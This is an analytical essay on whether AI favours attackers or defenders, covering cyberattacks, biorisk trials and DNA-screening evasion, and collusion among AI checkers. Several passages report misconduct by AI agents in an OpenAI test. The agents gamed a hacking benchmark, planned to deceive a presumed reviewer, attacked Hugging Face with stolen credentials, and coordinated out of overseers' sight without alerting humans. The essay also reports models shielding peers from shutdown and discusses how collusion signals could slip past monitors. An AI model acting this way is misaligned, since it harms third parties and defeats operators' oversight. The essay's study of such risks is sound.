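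Tabarrok's evidence includes a graph of deaths in conflict over several centuries, which has no clear long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance between attack and defence. A country may avoid war because attack is hard, or because attack is so easy that everyone spends heavily on deterrence.

The same objection applies to counting break-ins. PHP2Shell caused few known break-ins, but Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution, and Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the website that carried its advice. PHP's developers worked around the clock, including weekends. The balance looks poor for defenders here in terms of the resources each side needs, since an attacker needs almost none to send another million requests.

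*A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* makes a better argument for stability. It compares fears that attackers will gain an overwhelming advantage with old predictions that the world would run out of oil. When oil became expensive, people looked for more of it and used less. Similarly, when attacks become cheap, defenders have more reason to invest. The two days of frantic patching in October and the effort companies like Mozilla put into their own code are good examples.

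This depends on defenders having time to respond, and on the people who could prevent the harm also being the ones who suffer it. Oil prices rose over years, while attempted attacks on PHP rose from thousands to millions in a day. One of the programs that Sophos blocked was a likely variant of Mirai, which takes over machines to flood other people's websites with traffic. The owner of a neglected server might never notice that it was being used in such an attack, so they would have little reason to pay for the update.

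## Biological attack and defence

An owner can patch even a neglected server within minutes of deciding to, but protecting people from a new disease is much harder. An AI system might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but doctors would still have to test it, factories make it and nurses inject it. An attacker with a contagious pathogen might need only one successful release. Biology is therefore the hardest case for countervailing AI, and the one where Barten and Martin's warning about a single undefended route matters most.

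Attackers have to work with physical materials too, and so far this has probably protected people more than any deliberate defence. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that biological attacks are rare partly because the people who want to commit them seldom have the expertise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will give them that expertise.

Slow laboratory work hurts defenders more than attackers, though. An attacker can fail in private for years before releasing anything, while defenders who start work after the release are already late. Much of the outcome therefore depends on which defences are in place before the release.

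### How much AI has helped novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on attackers. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, which used a harmless virus and together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

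Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial does not rule out a large effect of AI in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or raised it from 6.6% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to succeed. They calculated afterwards that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

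Other results from the trial suggest the models helped a little. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of those without it, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

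In the group without AI, five people with no training but with internet access completed the core tasks in eight weeks, which is somewhat worrying. But they had help that a terrorist would not have. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not require anyone to combine the steps into one project.

Predictions about newer models depend on why these ones helped so little. One explanation is *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people get from practice and can't easily learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, which fits this explanation. But Homeland Security News Wire reports that a later analysis of the participants' conversations, by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Better models could correct wrong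 advice much sooner than they could give someone manual skill.

AI's scores on written tests were already high. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a 322-question test on troubleshooting virology experiments. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. The novices would have scored higher by copying the model's answers. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by one of the trial's researchers, says he had wanted to measure this gap between test scores and what a novice can do.

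There still appears to be no published laboratory trial of this kind with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. A large effect in a new trial would be bad news, but it would raise the danger less than proportionally. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected a fivefold improvement among novices to go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Similar forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help in the first trial.

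### What developers concluded in 2026

Without newer trials, the main evidence is developers' judgements of their own models. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which hugobowne summarises in *CB Threat Models*. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use existing weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could give a well-resourced team the very rare expertise needed for a new weapon.

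Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, and it treats several later models the same way. It judged that the newer Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that this is likely, based on the public evidence, but criticizes the process. The conclusion relied heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also estimated that the human competitors in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic had let outsiders assess other risks before release but disclosed no such assessment of CB risk.

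Anthropic's decision to treat its models as CB-1 doesn't necessarily contradict the trial. The models are about a year newer than those in the trial, and a developer that can't rule out a danger may reasonably act as if it exists. The decision doesn't show that novices can make weapons with these models, which only a trial could establish.

A company that makes this judgement has to keep its safeguards on. Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on its contractors' traffic between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access.

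Filters can also hinder defenders, as they did at Hugging Face. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind told The Irish Times that the information used to create a biological weapon is also used to create a vaccine (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic therefore vet some users for access to more advanced capabilities. Vetting should work better in biology than in computing, because most legitimate virologists belong to institutions that can vouch for them.

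### How long each defence takes

Biological defence has several stages, and AI speeds up some parts of each stage much more than others. The times below are rough and are based mostly on the Covid pandemic.

| Defence | Typical time | What AI can speed up | What it can't speed up much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Minutes per order, longer if a person reviews it | Recognising dangerous sequences | Vetting customers, getting every supplier to screen |
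| Early detection | Days to weeks | Spotting an unusual pathogen in the data | Collecting and transporting samples |
| Masks | Minutes if people have them, months if factories must expand | Planning deliveries | Manufacturing, persuading people to wear them |
| Clean air | Months or years to install, under an hour to clean a room | Choosing where equipment would help most | Fitting and maintaining it |
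| Existing drugs | About three months to test | Choosing which to try | Waiting to see which patients recover |
| New vaccines | Days to design, about 11 months to approve | Design, analysis of trial data | Trials, factories, delivery |

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories buy custom DNA from specialist companies, which usually deliver within days. Many of these companies use software to compare each order with the genes of known toxins and pathogens. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* calls the ordering stage the most promising place to intervene at present, because an order reveals what someone wants and who they are. However, the software can miss a dangerous gene if someone has altered its sequence.

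In October 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft began testing whether AI could change the sequence of a harmful protein while preserving its function. The full study used openly available AI tools to design about 75,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, with different sequences that might still work in the same way. The researchers then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs.

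The programs recognised nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. Two of the four programs did fairly well from the start, one had mixed results and one let most variants through (Schneier, 2025, *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*). The weakest caught only about 23% of the variants (Ticong, 2025, *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*).

The researchers treated this like a software flaw. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* recounts that they worked quietly with the screening companies for ten months to build a patch and send it to DNA suppliers around the world. Average detection rose to 72% of all variants, and many of the rest would probably not have worked as toxins. The patched programs caught an average of 97% of the variants that computer models rated as more likely to work, according to Wittmann, Alexanian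 and colleagues in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an early version of the paper that *Science* published in October 2025.

About 3% of the more worrying variants still got through. Nobody knows how dangerous they were, because the researchers never made any of the proteins. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience also says in Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins. That is comforting, but it means almost every alarm is false, as with the alarms on the hospital's network.

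This is one of the better examples of AI-related defence working. The repair went more smoothly than PHP's, partly because the patch had to reach a limited number of companies rather than tens of millions of servers. The secret also did not leak. But the design tools were already public, so attackers had at least ten months in which they could have exploited the flaw, and this probably did no harm only because nobody did.

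Bruce Schneier was cautiously optimistic about AI and computer security in 2018, but in biology he expected AI to improve faster at creating something deadly than at detecting the components. The first follow-up is more encouraging. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave the patched programs a harder version of the test. Two did well without changes, and the other two improved after further updates. A separate laboratory experiment with harmless proteins suggested that current design tools may be unable to make a protein that both works and looks different enough to escape the patched software.

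Schneier could still be right. Wittmann and colleagues say the existing programs would become ineffective if AI could design working proteins that hardly resemble natural ones. Screeners would then have to predict what a sequence does, and no program that can do this is ready for use. The original study also mostly tested one checkpoint, and many of its proteins were toxins, which can kill people but can't spread from person to person.

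More ordinary gaps in the security of DNA orders may matter sooner. Some DNA companies do not screen orders at all, so better screening software does not help with them. IFP counted fewer than 50 people in the world working full-time on the security of DNA orders. The United States imposed new rules on these orders in 2026, which biosecurity experts praised with reservations, according to Homeland Security News Wire.

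### Finding an outbreak early

If an attacker gets past every checkpoint, defenders next need to detect the outbreak. Doctors in Wuhan recognised an unusual pneumonia in late December 2019, probably several weeks after the first infections, and scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. Regularly sequencing genetic material in sewage or samples from travellers could give an earlier warning, even of a pathogen nobody was looking for.

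Early warning is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, 100 cases become about 100,000 in a month. Detecting the outbreak six days sooner means there are only a quarter as many cases when the response begins.

AI is well suited to picking out an odd sequence among billions of ordinary ones. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* explains that AI-designed proteins can also help capture a pathogen from a sample so that a test can find it. But if a sample takes five days to reach a laboratory and two days to analyse, instant analysis saves only two of the seven days. Saving the other five requires more collection points, couriers and sequencing machines.

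Governments have to pay for biodefence whether or not an attack ever comes. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had scaled back some biodefence funding and that key federal posts were empty. Better AI models won't help detect an attack if nobody is assigned to respond to their warnings.

### Vaccines and treatments

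Moderna finished designing its Covid vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March 2020, the final trial began in late July with about 30,000 people, and American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. The design took two of the 342 days between the genome's publication and authorisation, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1% of the time.

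That slightly understates how much AI could help, because scientists had already spent years studying related viruses. For an unfamiliar pathogen, AI might save months of research and produce a better first vaccine candidate, which would reduce the risk of a failed trial. But volunteers' immune systems would still need weeks to respond, and researchers would have to wait for enough people to encounter the disease. Delivery is even slower. A year after the first Covid-19 vaccines were approved, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

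The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the time from recognising a new threat to having a vaccine ready for initial use to 100 days. That would be a major achievement, but an outbreak that doubled every three days would double 33 times in that period, enough to go from a single case to everyone on Earth. Real outbreaks slow down before that because people change their behaviour and many become immune, but a vaccine in 100 days helps much less if nothing has slowed the disease in the meantime.

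Existing drugs can be put to use sooner than new ones. In June 2020, after about three months, a British trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among Covid patients on ventilators by about a third. Even if AI had suggested dexamethasone on the first day of the pandemic, doctors would still have needed to test it on thousands of patients to find out whether it worked.

Governments are nevertheless investing in research, which AI can speed up. Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in late 2026 with £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab aims to accelerate research on medicines and vaccines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a weapon. The money will probably achieve more if some of it goes to trials and factories.

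### Masks and clean air

Optimists such as Vitalik Buterin would rely more on *passive defences*, which work without anyone having to identify the pathogen. Masks, ventilation, air filters and germicidal ultraviolet light are the main examples.

The argument is strong because this part of the defence doesn't require AI that matches the attacker's. An attacker's AI might design a virus that evades existing vaccines and tests, but the virus would still have to travel through the air in particles, and a good filter captures those whatever genes they contain. A filter also can't be misaligned, and no developer or government can withdraw it overnight, the way Fable was withdrawn.

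Passive defences don't have to be perfect. If an infected person breathes out germs at a steady rate in a well-mixed room, the concentration of germs settles at a level inversely proportional to their removal rate. Raising that rate from the equivalent of two complete air changes an hour to eight therefore cuts the concentration by three-quarters.

A patient with a disease might infect three others on average, half of them in buildings that could have cleaner air. If infections fall in proportion to the concentration of the pathogen in the air, the improvement prevents three-quarters of the infections in those buildings, and each patient infects about 1.9 people. The outbreak still grows, but much more slowly, with one original case leading to about 540 new cases in the tenth round of infection instead of 59,000. If masks then halve the remaining infections, each patient infects 0.94 people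 on average and the outbreak shrinks.

These numbers are only an illustration, and they show where optimists overstate their case. Clean air doesn't work against every pathogen. It does little against diseases that spread by touch, food, water or insects, and it helps less when people are close together or at home with a sick relative. A mask protects only someone who wears it properly, and by the second year of Covid many people were refusing to wear one.

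The other problem is that fitting better ventilation in schools, offices and hospitals would take years, which may be longer than the few months that separate open-weight models from the frontier. A government could stockpile reusable masks for hospital staff, power workers and food suppliers well before it finished upgrading the buildings, and those workers could then keep essential services going while everyone else stayed at home.

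Unlike most preparations for catastrophe, cleaner air benefits people even if the catastrophe never happens. An office with good filters should have fewer colds and less flu every winter. But building owners, like the owners of neglected servers, would be paying for protection that mostly benefits other people, so many will probably not install filters unless a government requires it or helps with the cost.

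## Whether AI systems check one another or act together

Some defences, such as air filters, work whether or not anyone can trust AI, but others depend on AI systems restraining each other. David Brin wants rival AIs to report each other's misconduct, and Holden Karnofsky hopes that developers can use some models to supervise others. Such plans fail if the systems collude against the people they are supposed to serve, or if they are honest but all miss the same problem.

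### Why collusion might be hard to keep up

The engineer Eric Drexler made the main argument against worrying about collusion in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects advanced AI to be more like a large collection of services that each do a particular job than a single mind with its own aims. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he again asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely selfish superintelligence. He concludes that people can "readily" avoid collusion among systems that only answer questions. If so, people could use very capable AI to work on AI safety without trusting any one system.

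To collude, AI systems have to recognise an opportunity, agree on a plan and rely on each other to stick to it. This is harder if they have different abilities, knowledge and tasks. Their operators can make it harder still by giving them opposing goals, preventing them from communicating and wiping their memories between jobs.

Suppose several different AI systems check a power company's software, and a hidden back door survives only if all of them keep quiet about it. If each has an independent 90% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all of them do is 59% with five systems and 12% with twenty.

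A selfish system would also consider what the others are likely to do. Suppose each of the twenty gets a prize if they all keep quiet, and nothing if another system reports the back door first. A system that expects each of the other 19 to keep quiet with 90% probability has only a 13.5% chance of the prize, so it should report the back door for any certain reward worth more than that share of the prize. If it puts the probability at 99%, the reward has to be worth more than 83% of the prize. Distrust between the systems therefore protects people, and operators have a reason to keep the systems unsure of one another.

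AI systems may not reliably check one another, because systems much cleverer than their operators may also be much better at predicting each other. If they would all gain by cooperating, they might find a way to do it that nobody had thought to block. Giving them different goals may not help much. Two AIs that want the world's resources for different purposes could both prefer tossing a coin for all of them to leaving humans in charge. Cooperation would offer them nothing only if their goals were exactly opposed, so that every gain for one was an equal loss for the other, and nobody knows how to give advanced AI systems such goals.

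Drexler's narrow services would at least have fewer chances to bargain, since each would do a limited job and stop. His argument seems fairly strong for systems not far beyond today's, if their operators keep them apart. There is no proof either way for superintelligence. The reward for reporting also depends on someone being able to check the report, which is much easier for a report of a back door than for a warning about another AI's long-term intentions.

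### Prices that rise without an agreement

Competitors sometimes cooperate without communicating. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had AI agents set prices for competing products in a simulated market. They told the agents to seek long-run profit, without telling them to collude. The agents could see each other's past prices but could not send messages. The agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high the prices went. Their written plans suggested that they were trying to avoid price wars.

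This is a good strategy for a seller that expects to meet the same competitor again. Suppose two shops each earn $100 a day at a high price. One could undercut the other and earn $150 today, but the other would then match its price, and both would earn $60 a day after that. Over ten days, a shop would earn $690 by undercutting, compared with $1,000 if both kept their prices high. If they competed for only one day, it would earn more by undercutting.

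The same could happen between two AI systems that review each other's work every day. If each loses marks whenever the other reports a mistake, both will score better by letting each other's mistakes pass. Each can learn from the other's behaviour that if it is lenient, the other will be too, so they don't need a secret channel. Using a different reviewer for each job and giving it no memory of earlier jobs should weaken this incentive.

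However, the pricing agents were doing what their owners wanted, and it was customers who suffered, so the experiment doesn't show that AI systems will cooperate against their own operators. It was also a simulation with older models. But it is some evidence against an assumption that Brin's and LeCun's arguments both depend on, that AI systems with conflicting interests will keep fighting each other.

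### How OpenAI's agents came to act together

The most detailed record of AI systems cooperating against their operator's wishes comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it chose which dates they could examine and could redact private information.

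OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, known as a flag. The task writers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, so agents assigned those programs had a strong reason to look for a way to cheat.

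The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they installed software through the same internal service, Artifactory. On 8 July, one agent with an impossible task noticed that it could create folders there and that other agents could read the folders' names. It created a folder whose name was a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages this way.

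By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. They had worked out how to calculate the flags within the first few hours, and could have got full marks by submitting them. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected another AI to read the records of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated. So they spent days trying to deceive this reviewer, although OpenAI had not set one up.

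That effort led to Hugging Face, where the agents tried to find out how the scoring worked. On 10 July one of them posted working Hugging Face passwords it had found on the public internet. The next day a method for making the company's servers reveal private files succeeded, and hundreds of agents stopped their other work to join in. About 700 took part in the attack in all. Of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the message board at the time, more than 90% joined.

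They were surprisingly well organised. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and many of the recipients delegated parts of their work. The agents had conventions for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. These didn't always work, and one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. After an agent mistakenly posted under another's name, some agents started signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had written them.

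Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own results, so that the group could learn more about the scoring system. Recruiting agents looked for others that had nearly used up their computing budgets, and pressured those that hesitated. Drexler argues that even selfish systems can be kept from colluding, but these agents were often unselfish towards each other, so a reward for informing might have affected them less than his argument suggests.

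### Whether any agent objected

A few agents held back or stopped another agent. One declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulating a person, and the agent that had suggested the email complied. A third decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

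More often, an agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task and carried on. One wrote in its reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

As far as METR could tell, no agent tried to alert a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some of these treated reporting as outside their task, while others saw no way to reach anyone. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, where the readers included the agents they were concerned about.

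If each of the 1,200 agents had had an independent 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would was about 1 in 170,000. Either the probability was far below 1%, or the agents' choices were strongly linked. Both are plausible for copies of the same model in nearly the same situation. The calculation for the twenty systems checking the power company can therefore be misleading, because twenty copies may behave much more like one system than like twenty.

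People missed opportunities to intervene too. According to OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on call traced it to agents using Artifactory as an improvised message board. They advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 6 July OpenAI replaced that copy of Artifactory, which wiped the messages. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had found another way to communicate. Staff might have responded to a report from an agent the same way they responded to the alarm.

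### Why this was a weak test of rivalry

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Some of that training happened while agents were using an earlier unauthorised message board. OpenAI also lets agents delegate work to each other in some of its training and tests, so a request from another agent may have looked like a normal instruction.

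The agents also had the same goal. A trick that fooled the scoring system for one would probably work for the others, and nobody had offered a reward for exposing it. They had days to talk in a shared space. Nearly all the conditions that make collusion difficult were absent.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the closest to an outsider, and its agents joined in. One reproduced an attack that the research model had developed and used it to run commands on a Hugging Face server. But both models came from the same company, and their agents were working on the same kind of task. The attack is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic's model would report OpenAI's, or whether Brin's registered rivals would restrain each other.

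The attack is much better evidence against relying only on the number of AI systems. A developer that runs a thousand copies of a model doesn't get a thousand independent guards, even if it assigns half of them to watch the others.

It also suggests that malicious actors might be able to recruit agents by posting convincing messages on such a board, without stealing a model or getting past its developer's filters. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* reports that OpenAI identified "agents adopting goals from one another" as one of the incident's causes. The agents' signatures would have given little protection, because they showed that two messages had the same author but not that the author was an OpenAI agent or meant well.

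### Shared blind spots

METR's investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. They found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled it a harmless diagnostic test. Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy of Sol to review the case, it answered that the first copy might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. METR saw no sign that either copy was lying, though it could not rule out that Sol had misled it elsewhere. Sol may well just have reasoned in the same way as the agents it was reviewing.

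Two checkers can therefore fail together without cooperating. Suppose each misses a share *p* of problems, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that they always miss the same ones. The share that both miss is

*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*).

If two AI checkers each miss 10% of problems and their misses are independent, 1% of problems will get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, 6.4% will. Out of 1,000 malicious changes to a hospital's software, that means 64 missed by both checkers instead of 10.

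Adding more checkers may not help. One way to get a correlation of 0.6 is for every checker to miss the same 6.25% of problems and for each to independently miss 4% of the rest. A third checker then reduces the share of problems that get through from 6.4% to about 6.26%, and adding more can't reduce it below 6.25%. If the three checkers' misses were all independent, the share would be 0.1%.

A second checker that misses more problems can be more useful than a better one if its mistakes differ from the first checker's. Suppose the first checker misses 10% of problems. If the second misses half, but independently of the first, 5% get past both, compared with 6.4% for two correlated checkers that each miss 10%. A hospital might therefore gain more from a simple program that blocks unexpected changes, or an engineer who reads a sample of them, than from another leading AI model.

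### How similar the models' mistakes are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time.

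Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company or used the same basic design. A defender could respond by using models from different companies, but the more accurate models also tended to make similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods, so models from different companies may be less diverse than they seem.

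Shashwat Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that also accounts for the models' confidence. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A developer that uses one model to approve another's work may therefore be measuring resemblance as well as quality.

Neither result provides a value for *r*. Kim and colleagues looked mainly at how often two models chose the *same* wrong answer when both were wrong. To work out how many attacks get past two checkers, we need to know how often both are wrong. Part of the trend may also come from the questions, because good models err mostly on the hard ones, where one wrong answer may be especially plausible. Finding a back door that somebody has tried to hide is also a very different task from answering exam questions.

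If a hospital's defensive AI is an open-weight model, a criminal gang can run its own copy, privately test a thousand versions of an attack against it, and send only a version that the copy failed to detect. The hospital's AI could then miss nearly all of that gang's attacks, even if it catches 90% of ordinary ones. A second checker that the gang can't obtain would help if it has different blind spots.

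### Testing the checkers

Defenders can measure some of this by planting problems whose answers they already know. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, who was also the Redwood Research member of the METR team, and colleagues studied how to use a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its overseers. In one of their methods, a copy of the untrusted model checks the original's work, and the researchers mix in programs that people have deliberately made unsafe. If the checker lets the unsafe programs through, its operators know they can't rely on it.

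If an honest checker misses 10% of planted problems, the chance that it misses all of five independent ones is 1 in 100,000. A checker that misses all five is therefore almost certainly broken or colluding. The test also helps operators find shared blind spots, because they can see which planted problems every checker misses.

Planting problems to test a checker is less reliable if the checker cooperates selectively. Two copies of a model might both treat an odd but harmless-looking phrase as a signal. The checker would then report every planted problem, since none contained the signal, and let through a real one that did. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also tried having a more trusted model rewrite the work before the checker saw it, which could remove such signals. The planted problems also have to look real, which will become harder as models get better at recognising tests.

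Researchers have found that models sometimes, without being told to, shield other models from being shut down or corrected, so there is some reason to look for selective cooperation.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Another approach is debate, in which two models defend opposite answers to a question and a judge who knows less than they do decides which is right. Only one can win, so within the debate neither gains by covering up for the other. Proponents hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one.

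Early results were encouraging. Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The questions were about long passages that only the debaters could read, though the judges could see which quotations were genuine. After a debate, AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% without any help. Human judges did so 88% of the time, compared with 60%.

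Much of that benefit may have come from giving the judges information they lacked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate generally worked better than listening to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. It also worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but not consistently when the judge already had the same information.

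In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues examined what happens as the gap in ability grows, using ratings like those of chess players. In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent would be expected to score about 9%. At the same gap, the weaker overseer succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate game, but only about 10% of the time when it had to notice a back door in a program. Debate was the best of the games they tried, but a 52% success rate is far too low for a hospital's ventilators. These were simplified games, and the figures could be quite different in real use.

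Discussion can also make models less accurate when none of them has a reason to disagree. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), by Andrea Wynn and colleagues, found that models sometimes abandoned a correct answer after reading another model's mistaken reasoning, even in groups where stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face because their peers were doing it may have shown a more serious form of this tendency.

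A dishonest debater can also hide a false claim inside an argument with hundreds of steps. Its opponent may recognize that the conclusion is wrong but fail to find the faulty step, which leaves the judge with no good reason to believe the opponent. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed that one model break its claim into smaller ones and the other estimate how likely each is to be true. They proved that under certain conditions an honest debater can win without needing vastly more computing power than a dishonest one. One condition is that the argument must not depend on tiny changes in the estimates, and it is unclear how many real arguments would meet it.

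Debate also has only two participants, so it lacks the large and varied group that Drexler relies on. If both models had a goal that outweighed winning, such as avoiding human correction, they could argue convincingly while leaving out the one fact that mattered. Using models from different companies should make this less likely, though they could still miss the same fact by accident.

Debate is most useful for defending against malicious actors before they attack. Two models could argue about whether a patch is safe for a hospital's ventilators while an engineer listens and decides. A gang planning to attack the hospital won't submit its own AI to a debate, and there may be no time for one once the attack has begun.

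## Whether competition between developers and between states makes AI safer

Copies of one model are poor checks on each other, so a plan that relies on rival AI systems will usually need rival developers. But rivalry between developers can reduce the safety gained from rivalry between their models. Two models might reliably catch each other's mistakes while the companies that built them rush both to market without enough testing.

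Competition between developers isn't strictly necessary. Yoshua Bengio's defensive laboratories would be separate but not commercial rivals, and one company could build several dissimilar models. In 2026, though, the most capable models came from companies that were competing hard for customers.

### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety competing developers would give up in order to win. Their model has five parts:

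- Some number of teams, *n*, race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
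- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* measures enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race. When it is small, a team can easily overtake the others by cutting corners.

If five teams compete with µ = 2 and *e* = 1, and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all five choose the same level of safety and each has a one-in-five chance of winning. If that level is 40%, a team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point. Winning is worth 0.4 more to the team than letting a rival win, so it gains 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002. But it also adds a 1% chance of disaster in the one case in five where it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002.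 The gain equals the loss, so no team has a reason to change, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If all the teams had started at 80% safety, the gain from cutting safety would have been twice the loss, so they would have cut it.

In general, teams that know nothing about capability settle at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

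| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

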